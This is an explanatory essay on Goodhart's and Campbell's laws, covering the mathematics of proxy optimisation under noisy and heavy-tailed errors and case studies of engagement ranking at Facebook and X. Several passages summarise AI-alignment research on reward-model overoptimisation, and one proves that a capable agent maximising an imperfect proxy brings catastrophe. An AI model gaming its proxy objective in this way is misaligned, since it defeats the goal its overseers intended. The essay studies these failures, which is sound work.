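# Goodhart's law in social metrics, and whether collective behaviour can be steered covertly

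## What are Goodhart's law and covert steering?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people start using it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the remark about monetary policy in 1975. People now apply it to exam results, hospital waiting times, and the prices, poll results and click counts from which a society learns about itself. Covert steering means deliberately shaping a result that many people produce together, such as an election or a hit song, through influence they cannot see. The two subjects are connected because such measures influence the people whose behaviour they summarise.

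Institutions rely on such numbers because they can rarely observe what they care about. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. The goal is what the person or institution using the measure wants, and the proxy is the measurable quantity they use in its place.

Emergency care is an everyday example. The British government wanted hospitals to treat emergency patients promptly, so it measured them against a four-hour target. *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from the Independent Social Research Foundation, recounts Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's findings on how hospitals met the target. Some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations elsewhere during the weeks of measurement. Some kept patients queuing in ambulances until managers were sure of seeing them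 within four hours of admission, and some put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds. The figures looked good, but they left out the time patients spent waiting in ambulances.

The managers were acting as optimisers. An optimiser is any person, organisation or program that selects actions because they raise a chosen number or bring about a chosen outcome. The managers damaged the link between waiting figures and prompt care. This is a Goodhart effect, in which optimising a proxy weakens or reverses its link to the goal.

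### Where the law came from

Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote the paper that contains the law, according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*. Central banks at the time wanted a quantity they could manage in order to control inflation. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he recalled that each country tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a surge of inflation could explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

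At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart turned this into a law, stating that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". The conference papers came out in 1976, and the Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the meeting, lists his paper as the first reference to the law. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. Decades later, in an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he said he was better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

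The words "tend to" matter. A biographical note, *Charles Goodhart*, quotes a second version from his book *Monetary Theory and Practice* that says the regularity "will collapse", which is too strong. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, an essay on the blog Unintended Consequences, quotes a counterexample from the economist Noah Smith. Populations that wash their hands more have less communicable disease, and this remained true after governments acted on it by promoting hand-washing. Smith concludes that even the milder version is "obviously false", but one exception does not refute a tendency. He is right, though, that pressure alone is not enough to make a regularity collapse. Hand-washing prevents disease, so more of it does some good whatever the motive. Had governments paid restaurants for each hand-wash recorded in a logbook, the logbooks would probably have become a poor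 measure of actual hand-washing.

The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell reached a similar conclusion while studying how to tell whether social programmes work. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) set out what people now call Campbell's law: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the part of social life it is meant to track.

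Campbell found a clear case of both in Soviet industry. Before planners set production goals, the total weight of a factory's output and the number of items it made were both useful measures of its productivity. Once they set goals, a nail factory would make its largest nails if the goal was weight and its smallest if the goal was number. The figures no longer indicated useful output, and the country also got the wrong nails. Campbell reported both problems in American policing too. Some places judged their police departments by the proportion of crimes solved, and administrators and the public put pressure on departments with low figures. Police could avoid this by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. In plea bargains, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell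 took this evidence seriously but called it "predominantly anecdotal". Neither man offered a proof or measured how often the failure occurs.

Campbell has the better claim to having noticed the problem first. He presented a version of his paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, also credits Campbell with noticing it first and Goodhart with noticing it independently.

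The most quoted wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her paper *'Improving ratings'* (1997) rephrased a line from Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern was writing about the auditing of British universities, a practice she traced back to the university examination. In 1792, a proposal at Cambridge called for examiners to mark every answer numerically so that they could rank the candidates. Once a number summed up a performance, people could aim at the number, and the more they came to expect good results, the less the results distinguished one candidate from another.

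Strathern's wording is easy to apply in other fields because it mentions neither money nor governments, but this generality also makes it vague. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, observe that people have stretched the law so far that its meaning may now be ambiguous. They describe it more narrowly as what happens when a metric that can improve a system is used so much that further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. On this reading, a proxy can work well for a while and fail only when someone optimises it too far. They also distinguish several mechanisms by which this happens.

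### Measurement error and surrogation

Many measures are flawed for reasons other than Goodhart's law. Campbell borrowed from psychology a distinction between constant error, which pushes every reading the same way, and variable error, which scatters readings at random. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a constant error. Both kinds can exist when nobody is trying to influence the number, and a statistician who knows their size can often allow for them. A Goodhart effect is harder to correct because people change their behaviour, so a correction based on how they used to behave may no longer fit.

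Campbell's comparison of Chicago's vote counts and census figures shows the difference. Elaborate precautions protected the vote counts from fraud, while few protected the census. Yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote counts, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had constantly tried to corrupt the counts. Until shortly before Campbell wrote, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. The census was known to miss many young Black men, but Campbell thought it was trustworthy because nobody had much reason to tamper with it.

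Surrogation is a different problem, in which the person using a measure comes to think of it as the goal. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2019) gives the example of an agency that tracks its progress by customer survey scores. Its employees come to think that their job is to raise the scores, and lose sight of serving the customer well. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, the accounting researchers who coined the term, found that incentive pay made surrogation worse, but that surrogation persisted when they removed the incentive.

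Surrogation can lead to a Goodhart effect, but so can deliberate gaming by people who know that the measure is not the goal. Campbell describes a teaching experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors earned money according to how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Whether they believed this, and so had surrogated, or were knowingly gaming the contract, the scores were equally worthless.

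### Steering and the four kinds of influence

A collective outcome is a result that many individual choices produce, such as an election result, a rent level or a hit song. Steering means acting on people's information, options or incentives to bring about a chosen collective outcome. Computer scientists use the word in much the same way. Predictions about people often change what those people do, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two mechanisms at work when this happens, learning and steering. Roughly, a company can fit its predictions to people as they are, or it can use its predictions to change what they do. A platform's performative power is the extent to which it can steer people in this way, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that firms with a lot of it can steer populations towards outcomes that are more profitable for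 them.

Influence can be open or covert. It is covert when the people under it cannot see that it exists, where it comes from or what it is for. Any one of these is enough. For example, an advertisement that readers can see is still covert influence if they cannot tell who paid for it. Felt autonomy is a person's experience that a choice was their own, whether or not it was. Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice someone's own, but the term can be used without settling that question.

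These definitions separate four cases that discussions of manipulation often treat as one. The simplest is open persuasion, such as when a canvasser says which party she works for and asks for a vote.

Disclosed nudging is less direct. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice that makes one option more likely and leaves the others available. It is disclosed if the people concerned can find out who made the change and why. Unintended Consequences describes a letter telling British taxpayers that nine out of ten people in their area were up to date with their payments. More of the recipients then paid. They could easily guess what the sender wanted, but it is less clear whether they knew why the letter included that sentence, so it can be hard to tell a disclosed nudge from a hidden one.

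Covert steering proper is hidden influence with an intended result. Campbell foresaw a version of it in the 1970s. He expected that if governments began to judge local services by opinion surveys, political organisations would campaign for particular answers and attempt something like ballot-box stuffing. Suppose an organisation did this secretly, and neighbours who read the published result took it for spontaneous opinion and adopted it. The organisation would have got the opinion it wanted, while each neighbour believed they had made up their own mind.

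Finally, influence can be unintended. Unintended Consequences cites a study of American retirement plans in which a change to the default options led more employees to save, but also left more of them in the default investment, a cautious fund, without the higher returns that shares might have earned them over the long run. Nobody intended that second effect. Similarly, a program that selects posts because they attract clicks may alter what a country argues about, although its owners wanted only the clicks. By the definition above, this is influence without steering, since nobody chose the outcome. It may be as large as the effect of steering, and the people affected may feel just as free. Anyone who alleges covert steering therefore has to show an aim and some concealment, as well as a change in collective behaviour.

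### How moving a number can move people

A social metric is a number that summarises the behaviour or opinion of many people, and it usually changes what it summarises. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that economic forecasts influence market prices and election predictions influence turnout. Campbell expected bandwagon effects, in which the published results of one survey sway the answers to the next. The tax letter relied on the same effect by adding a statistic about the neighbours to an ordinary reminder. An optimiser can therefore raise a metric by influencing the people it measures, or alter the metric to steer their behaviour or opinion.

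A published forecast could steer people even if it turns out to be accurate. Suppose that a pollster publishes a figure *p* for a candidate's share of the vote, and that voters who have seen it go on to give the candidate a share *f*(*p*). The poll is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*. As long as small changes in the published figure cause only small changes in the vote, at least one such figure must exist, and the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved a result of this kind in 1954. But there may be several. If publishing 40 per cent would produce a vote of 40 per cent, and publishing 60 would produce 60, the pollster could choose the winner by choosing which figure to publish, and either poll would be accurate. For this to happen, polls would have to influence voters very strongly.

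It also gives forecasters a motive to steer outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* argues that a forecaster who cares only about matching predictions to outcomes overlooks the better results available from steering those outcomes. A program built to minimise its prediction errors might therefore push people towards more predictable behaviour, even if its builders never thought of this.

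The first question is why social metrics fail when someone optimises them, and what happened when people did this on platforms, in markets and in polling. The second is whether an outside optimiser could bring about a chosen collective outcome while each participant still felt the choice was their own.

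## Why does a measure stop working when it is optimised?

A measure can fail under optimisation even when everyone involved is honest. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, in which someone ranks existing options and takes those with the highest scores. Causal failures require someone to act on the world in a way that changes the link between score and goal. Adversarial failures require a second party with different aims, who can cause the failure by acting or just by selecting.

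Regressional failure is the simplest kind. Suppose a magazine asks fifty residents in each of 500 towns how happy they are, and names the happiest town. The winner is probably a happy place, but it was probably also lucky in who answered, because a town with both advantages beats a town with only one. If the magazine repeats the survey a year later, the winner's score will most likely drop. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable. Any inexact measure contains some error, and selecting high scores also selects large upward errors.

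Extremal failure occurs when the highest scores come from conditions unlike those in which people learned to trust the measure. In ordinary elections, high turnout is a reasonable sign that citizens take an interest in politics. But the countries with the very highest turnout include some where the state forces people to vote or invents the figures. Instruments can also fail at extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for. Or the relationship between the measure and what it stands for may never have been as simple as it looked, just as a straight line can fit a gentle curve over a short stretch and miss it badly further along.

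In a causal failure, the person who relies on the measure raises it directly rather than by advancing the goal. Popular candidates tend to have many signs in people's gardens. A campaign that pays for more signs breaks this link, because signs are mostly a result of popularity and do little to increase it. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who changes the grades, which teaches the pupils nothing.

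Adversarial failure is caused by other people pursuing their own aims. In the usual example, the British authorities in India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Traders who rig a financial benchmark are another example. But the adversary does not have to be responding to a reward. A lobby that knows a minister reads only the most-signed petitions can slip its own demand into a petition that would have been popular anyway.

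These categories overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the failures often occur together. They count the altered grades as causal if the teacher uses the grades to judge learning, and as adversarial if the teacher works for someone else who does. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online essay about an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. It adds that the scheme defines some types by statistics and the adversarial type by people's motives, which makes it hard to show that the four are separate or that they cover every failure. Manheim replied that the paper had acknowledged the adversarial type was the least clear. In later work he argued that every failure involving several parties is one of the single-party failures, caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination. If he is right, "adversarial" describes who causes a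 failure, while the other three labels describe how it happens.

### What selection does to a noisy measure

The regressional case has a simple mathematical model:

*M* = *G* + *e*

Here *M* is the proxy, *G* is the goal, and *e* is the discrepancy, which is everything in the score other than the goal. Suppose *G* and *e* are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone scores *m*, how much of that score should we expect to be *G*?

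*G* and *e* follow the same curve and enter the sum in the same way, so nothing in the score favours one over the other. Their expected contributions must therefore be equal, and since the two add up to *m*, each is half of it:

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m*/2

The left-hand side is the average value of *G* among people who score *m*. For example, job candidates who score 4 have an average *G* of 2. If the spreads differ, the fraction is the variance of *G* divided by the sum of the two variances, so the more accurate the measure, the closer the average *G* is to the score.

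Selecting on *M* still helps here. Each extra point of score brings half a point of the goal, however high the score, so an employer who hires the top scorer makes the best choice available. She will be disappointed only if she took the score at face value. For this reason, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional failure is not Goodhart's law, since the measure was imperfect to begin with and is no worse at high scores.

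However, the correlation between *M* and *G* falls from 0.71 across the whole population to only about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent of scorers, because their scores lie close together while their errors still vary a good deal. The measure is still good for drawing up a shortlist but poor for ranking the people on it.

### Why heavy tails are dangerous

Now suppose *G* stays the same but the error *e* has a different distribution. It is always at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds any larger number *x* is 1/*x*³. This distribution has a heavy tail, which means that extreme values occur far more often than under a bell curve. An error above 10 occurs once in a thousand cases, whereas the normal error exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million.

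The new measure looks slightly better than the old one in everyday use, since it correlates with *G* at 0.76 over the whole population. The problem appears only when someone selects just the very highest scorers. The table shows the average *G* of the people selected, in standard deviations above the population average.

| Share selected on *M* | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 1.2 | 1.3 |
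| Top hundredth | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Top thousandth | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top millionth | 3.5 | 0.03 |

If an average person (*G* = 0) and a better one (*G* = 1) both need a score above 10, the average person needs an error above 10 and the better person an error above 9. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the better person is only 37 per cent more likely to pass. If the threshold is 100, the advantage shrinks to 3 per cent, because almost everyone who passes does so through a very large error, and such errors are equally likely for everyone. With the normal error, the advantage grows as the threshold rises. The better person is 7 times as likely to pass a threshold of 2, and 43 times as likely to pass a threshold of 4.

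*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a study of how developers train chatbots, proves a general version of this. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the selection threshold rises, the average value of the goal among those who pass falls to the average for everyone. If the error's tail is thinner than an exponential curve and the goal has no upper limit, that average grows without limit. The catastrophe in the title is milder than it sounds, because with independent errors even unlimited selection leaves the selector no worse off than picking at random, apart from the wasted effort.

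### Benign, weak and strong effects

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed the same equation by tracking the correlation between *M* and *G* among the top scorers. They call the effect weak if that correlation falls to zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong if it turns negative, so that further optimisation does harm. Which of these happens depends on the tails:

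- When goal and error are both normal, the correlation does go to zero, but extremely slowly.
- When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average goal rises to a plateau and stays there. This is a weak effect.
- When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, like the 1/*x*³ rule above, the average goal rises and then falls sharply. This is a strong effect.

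An independent error can make the correlation negative, so that among those who pass, worse candidates tend to have better scores. This happens because power-law errors that clear a higher bar also tend to overshoot it by more. In the example above, a person with *G* = 0 needs an error above 10 to clear a bar of 10. Such errors average 15, so that person scores 15 on average after passing. A person with *G* = 2 needs an error above only 8, which averages 12 and gives an average score of 14.

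El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, which is high for social science, the limit is roughly the top half. With 0.99 it is about the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are not a general rule, because harm began only at much more extreme selection when El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail as well.

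Optimising a measure can have far worse results when the measure's error depends on the goal. For example, a donor might rank charities by the outcomes they report. Honest charities can overstate their outcomes only a little, while fraudulent ones can overstate them enormously, so a sufficiently selective donor ends up funding frauds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that in such a setting the average value of the goal can fall without limit, even if the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

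El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the program has already shown. The proxy underestimated this drift, but its correlation with the user's real satisfaction was still 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the program, the best one scored 56,539 on the goal, while the version that scored highest on the proxy scored 986 on the goal. They do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it does show that optimising a proxy can fail badly even when the proxy correlates well with the goal.

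*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped the assumption of independence and redefined the labels by what happens to the goal. An effect is benign if the correlation fades but the goal still approaches its maximum, weak if the goal gets stuck below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The heavy-tailed column in the table is therefore strong by the 2024 definition, because the correlation turns negative, but weak by the 2025 definition, because the goal only falls back to average.

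Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that the effect is benign when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. In the normal case, the average goal changes in a straight line with the score, so a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful. They found a strong effect when the goal is exponential and large power-law errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that example, a thinner tail made the goal collapse faster, the opposite of what the earlier results would suggest. The effect therefore depends on how large errors are related to the goal as well as on how thick the tail is.

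Little is known about which case real measures belong to. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because finding the tail of the error would require a formula for the goal, and anyone who had that formula would not need a proxy. They suggest that strong effects are a plausible default for general-purpose AI, though the theorems do not establish this. Kwa and colleagues examined scores from two programs that rate text for chatbot training and found them mostly consistent with thin tails, but doubted that the errors were independent of the goal. In social life the breaking point may be easier to find than Maier and colleagues suggest, since an institution can sometimes check the goal directly in a small sample of cases.

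### What happens when people respond

In these models the errors are mostly due to luck. But people also change what they do when they know how others will judge them. Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between substance, such as preparing lessons, and display, such as tidying paperwork for the inspectors. An hour of substance adds 1 point to her inspection score and an hour of display adds 3, but pupils learn only from the substance.

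At first nothing depends on the score, and every teacher in the district spends four hours on substance for each hour on display. An hour of substance adds one point and an hour of display adds three, so a teacher who works ten hours scores 8 + 6 = 14, and one who works five hours scores 7. The score is always 1.75 times the hours of substance, so it is a perfect measure of what pupils get. Then the district starts to pay a bonus for each point. A teacher can gain two points by moving an hour from substance to display, without working longer, so she moves all of them. The ten-hour teacher's score rises from 14 to 30, and her pupils' lessons get no preparation.

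This is the multitask problem, described in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also affects how they divide their attention among their duties. In their model, the worker cares only about the total effort, not how it is divided, so rewarding one task draws effort away from the others. They show that if an unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of the kind they study may pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employer has a good measure of some other task. This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work willingly. On a fixed wage, the teacher has no reason to prefer display and will divide her hours as the school asks.

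Holmstrom and Milgrom note that homeowners seldom write penalties for delay into contracts with builders, although delays are common and disruptive. They argue that a penalty would make the builder hurry, and the owner would lose care and advice that no contract can specify. Commercial buyers do use such penalties, and Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that these buyers do so because they can specify and check the quality of the work. Facebook created a similar problem when it gave posts points for reactions and comments, because a writer could earn points without informing anybody.

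Governments face a related difficulty when they use past behaviour to predict how people will respond to a new policy. Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explains it with American football. A team has four attempts to advance the ball ten yards, and a team stuck near its own end nearly always kicks the ball away on the fourth. A statistician who knew nothing about football could predict this very accurately from past games, but the prediction would fail if the league allowed six attempts, because the team would stop kicking on the fourth. Robert Lucas had made the same argument about economic models in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and it is now called the Lucas critique. A new policy changes what people expect, and therefore what they decide, so it also changes the relationships that economists estimated under the old policy. For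 example, past data might show that output rises with inflation, but in Lucas's model firms produce more only when prices surprise them, so permanently higher inflation would not raise output once firms expected it. Lucas also calculated that a tax credit for investment might have several times the effect that a standard forecast implied, because the forecast treated the credit as permanent, while firms that expect a credit to end soon hurry to use it. He thought economists had some hope of forecasting how people will respond if a government announces a stable rule and people understand it.

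### When a proxy survives

Goodhart's law has exceptions, which the same models help identify. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that if both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers approaches 1, so the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter. For example, if a few inventions were worth vastly more than all the others and the judges' mistakes were modest by comparison, an invention with an enormous score would almost certainly be a great one.

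A proxy can also keep working when people try to raise it, if the easiest way to raise it also serves the goal, as with hand-washing. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for teaching basic skills does more good if teaching them also makes it easier to teach pupils to think. If tasks compete for time, an employer can still pay for quantity if she also checks quality, as factories that pay by the piece often do. She can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another on a more or less fixed wage.

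How hard someone optimises a measure also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of an AI agent, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect proxy brings about disaster unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. It also proves that even a crude proxy can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, which it calls "Goldilocks' Law". The table shows the same pattern on a small scale. The heavy-tailed measure was as good as the other for choosing the top tenth but almost worthless for choosing the top millionth.

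Comparing the correlations would not have predicted this, because the measure that failed had the higher correlation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that stronger optimisation does not always make results worse, so a proxy needs testing under the level of optimisation it will face. For a school inspection score, that would mean paying the bonus in a few schools first and checking separately what their pupils had learned.

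## What happened when social platforms optimised engagement?

Social media companies cannot directly observe whether users value what they see, so they use engagement as a proxy, meaning the clicks, comments, shares and time spent that their systems record. A feed algorithm selects and orders the posts each user sees, typically by predicting how likely the user is to respond to each post and putting the likeliest first. Engagement also brings in advertising revenue whether or not users are glad of the time they spent, so a company can keep profiting from engagement after it has stopped being a good measure of what users value.

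### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the site's News Feed would favour exchanges with friends and family over professionally made content. He said research had shown that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but presented the change as worthwhile. Facebook was accepting a fall in one proxy, time spent, to increase another, interaction, which seemed closer to the goal of well-being.

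The company also had a business motive, which it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017, and people wrote fewer posts of their own, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents. Staff never worked out why, but they feared that users would eventually leave.

The new system gave a post points for the interactions it produced. A like earned 1 point, a reaction (an emoji such as a heart or an angry face) or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

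Suppose, leaving the multipliers aside, that one person posts a photograph of the town's new library and another posts an insult about cyclists.

| Interaction | Points each | Library post | Cyclist post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 400 | 10 |
| Reactions | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| **Total points** | | **650** | **1,360** |

The insult scores more than twice as high as the photograph, with less than a fifth as many interactions. Four users trading ten comments each would be enough to supply all 40.

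The change worked by the company's own measures. In tests from August 2018, time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down. This is a Goodhart effect, because the company's measures improved while users' own judgement of the feed got worse.

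Publishers noticed which posts earned points. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals, he said, did poorly. Peretti had his own reasons to object, since BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Facebook's data scientists still took him seriously, and warned in a memo of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

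Political parties adapted too. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80 per cent, and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using them because they worked. The Polish estimate comes from a single unnamed party, which might prefer to blame Facebook for its tone. But researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

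Other numbers from the period are weaker evidence. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43 per cent in 15 months. But those months began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the algorithm changed, and the clashes alone could explain much of the rise.

Facebook's integrity team, whose job was to improve the quality of what people saw, proposed several fixes, including one for long chains of resharing. The algorithm boosted posts that it predicted people would keep sharing and commenting on as the posts travelled further from their source. Staff had found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. When Facebook reduced the boost for civic and health posts, less false content spread. This is the best evidence in the documents that the ranking itself did harm, because it comes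 from changing the ranking and observing the result.

The company adopted that fix for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then proposed extending it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the internal name for the interaction score, so Facebook was judging a change meant to correct the score's flaws by whether it lowered the score. In August 2021 the company announced wider tests of giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

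Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of ranking, replied that people exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the integrity team existed to limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Stone was answering a broader charge than his colleagues had made, since they had said only that the algorithm rewarded anger.

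### What engagement ranking selects

Outside researchers have since measured what engagement ranking selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the feed algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated both sets, shuffled together, for the emotions the author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves. They also said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

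Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets under any system, so the researchers compared the algorithm's selection with the most recent tweets from followed accounts to test whether the algorithm added anger beyond what users' choice of accounts would explain. The table gives the difference between the two in standard deviations (s.d.), so 0.5 means half the typical spread among tweets.

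| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more hostile to the other side (0.24 s.d.) and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 s.d.). Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm. For tweets in general, engagement barely worked as a proxy for what users wanted, since they only slightly preferred the algorithm's picks. It failed for political tweets, where users preferred the most recent posts from the accounts they followed.

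These effects are moderate, and they describe reactions to single tweets at one moment. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole. But the study may understate the effects, because writers who have learned what the algorithm rewards fill the chronological feed with the same kind of tweets. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment on the separate question of whether such feeds change political opinions.

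*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's broader values. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 active American users of X, matched to the national population on gender, ethnicity and party. They used each user's answers to rank 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. An AI model labelled the values expressed in posts, and the researchers checked which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmically ranked "For You" feed.

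The researchers reported how well values matched as a correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 exactly reversed. Users' own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people had chosen accounts that roughly suited them. The correlation with the values in posts the algorithm promoted was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When the researchers repeated the study, the Republican figure was 0.04. So the algorithm promoted posts that went mildly against Democrats' values and were close to neutral for Republicans.

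### How a hostile reply counts as interest

Epstein and colleagues traced the mismatch to replies. A user who supports gun control might see a politician mocking it and write a furious reply. The platform's record of that reply is the same whether she was furious or delighted. The next time a similar post is available, the algorithm predicts a higher chance that she will reply, multiplies that chance by the weight it gives to replies, and moves the post up her feed. She sees more such posts and answers some of them, which strengthens the prediction.

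According to Epstein and colleagues, X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that rate, a post with a 4 per cent chance of provoking a reply outranks one that the user is certain to like, if no other signals count. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says in Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms misread both as a desire for more.

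The engagement data fit this account. The posts people liked and reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, so replying was almost unrelated to whether the user shared the post's values. But the data cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8 per cent of those actions, about 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the loop still needs a causal test.

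Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly confirmed this in a response quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts written to make people angry), and that the company had known angry replies led to people seeing more of it. He also said that X had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude by giving far more weight to replies to friends' posts. If he is right, the problem was one badly chosen weight more than engagement as such, and X could have fixed it earlier.

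### Time-spent goals and the 2026 trials

Time spent is a cruder measure than replies, and in 2026 American courts examined how hard companies had tried to increase it. In the first case to reach a jury, in Los Angeles, the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had hooked her on Instagram and YouTube as a child and worsened her anxiety and depression. Her lawyers based her case on the products' design because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post.

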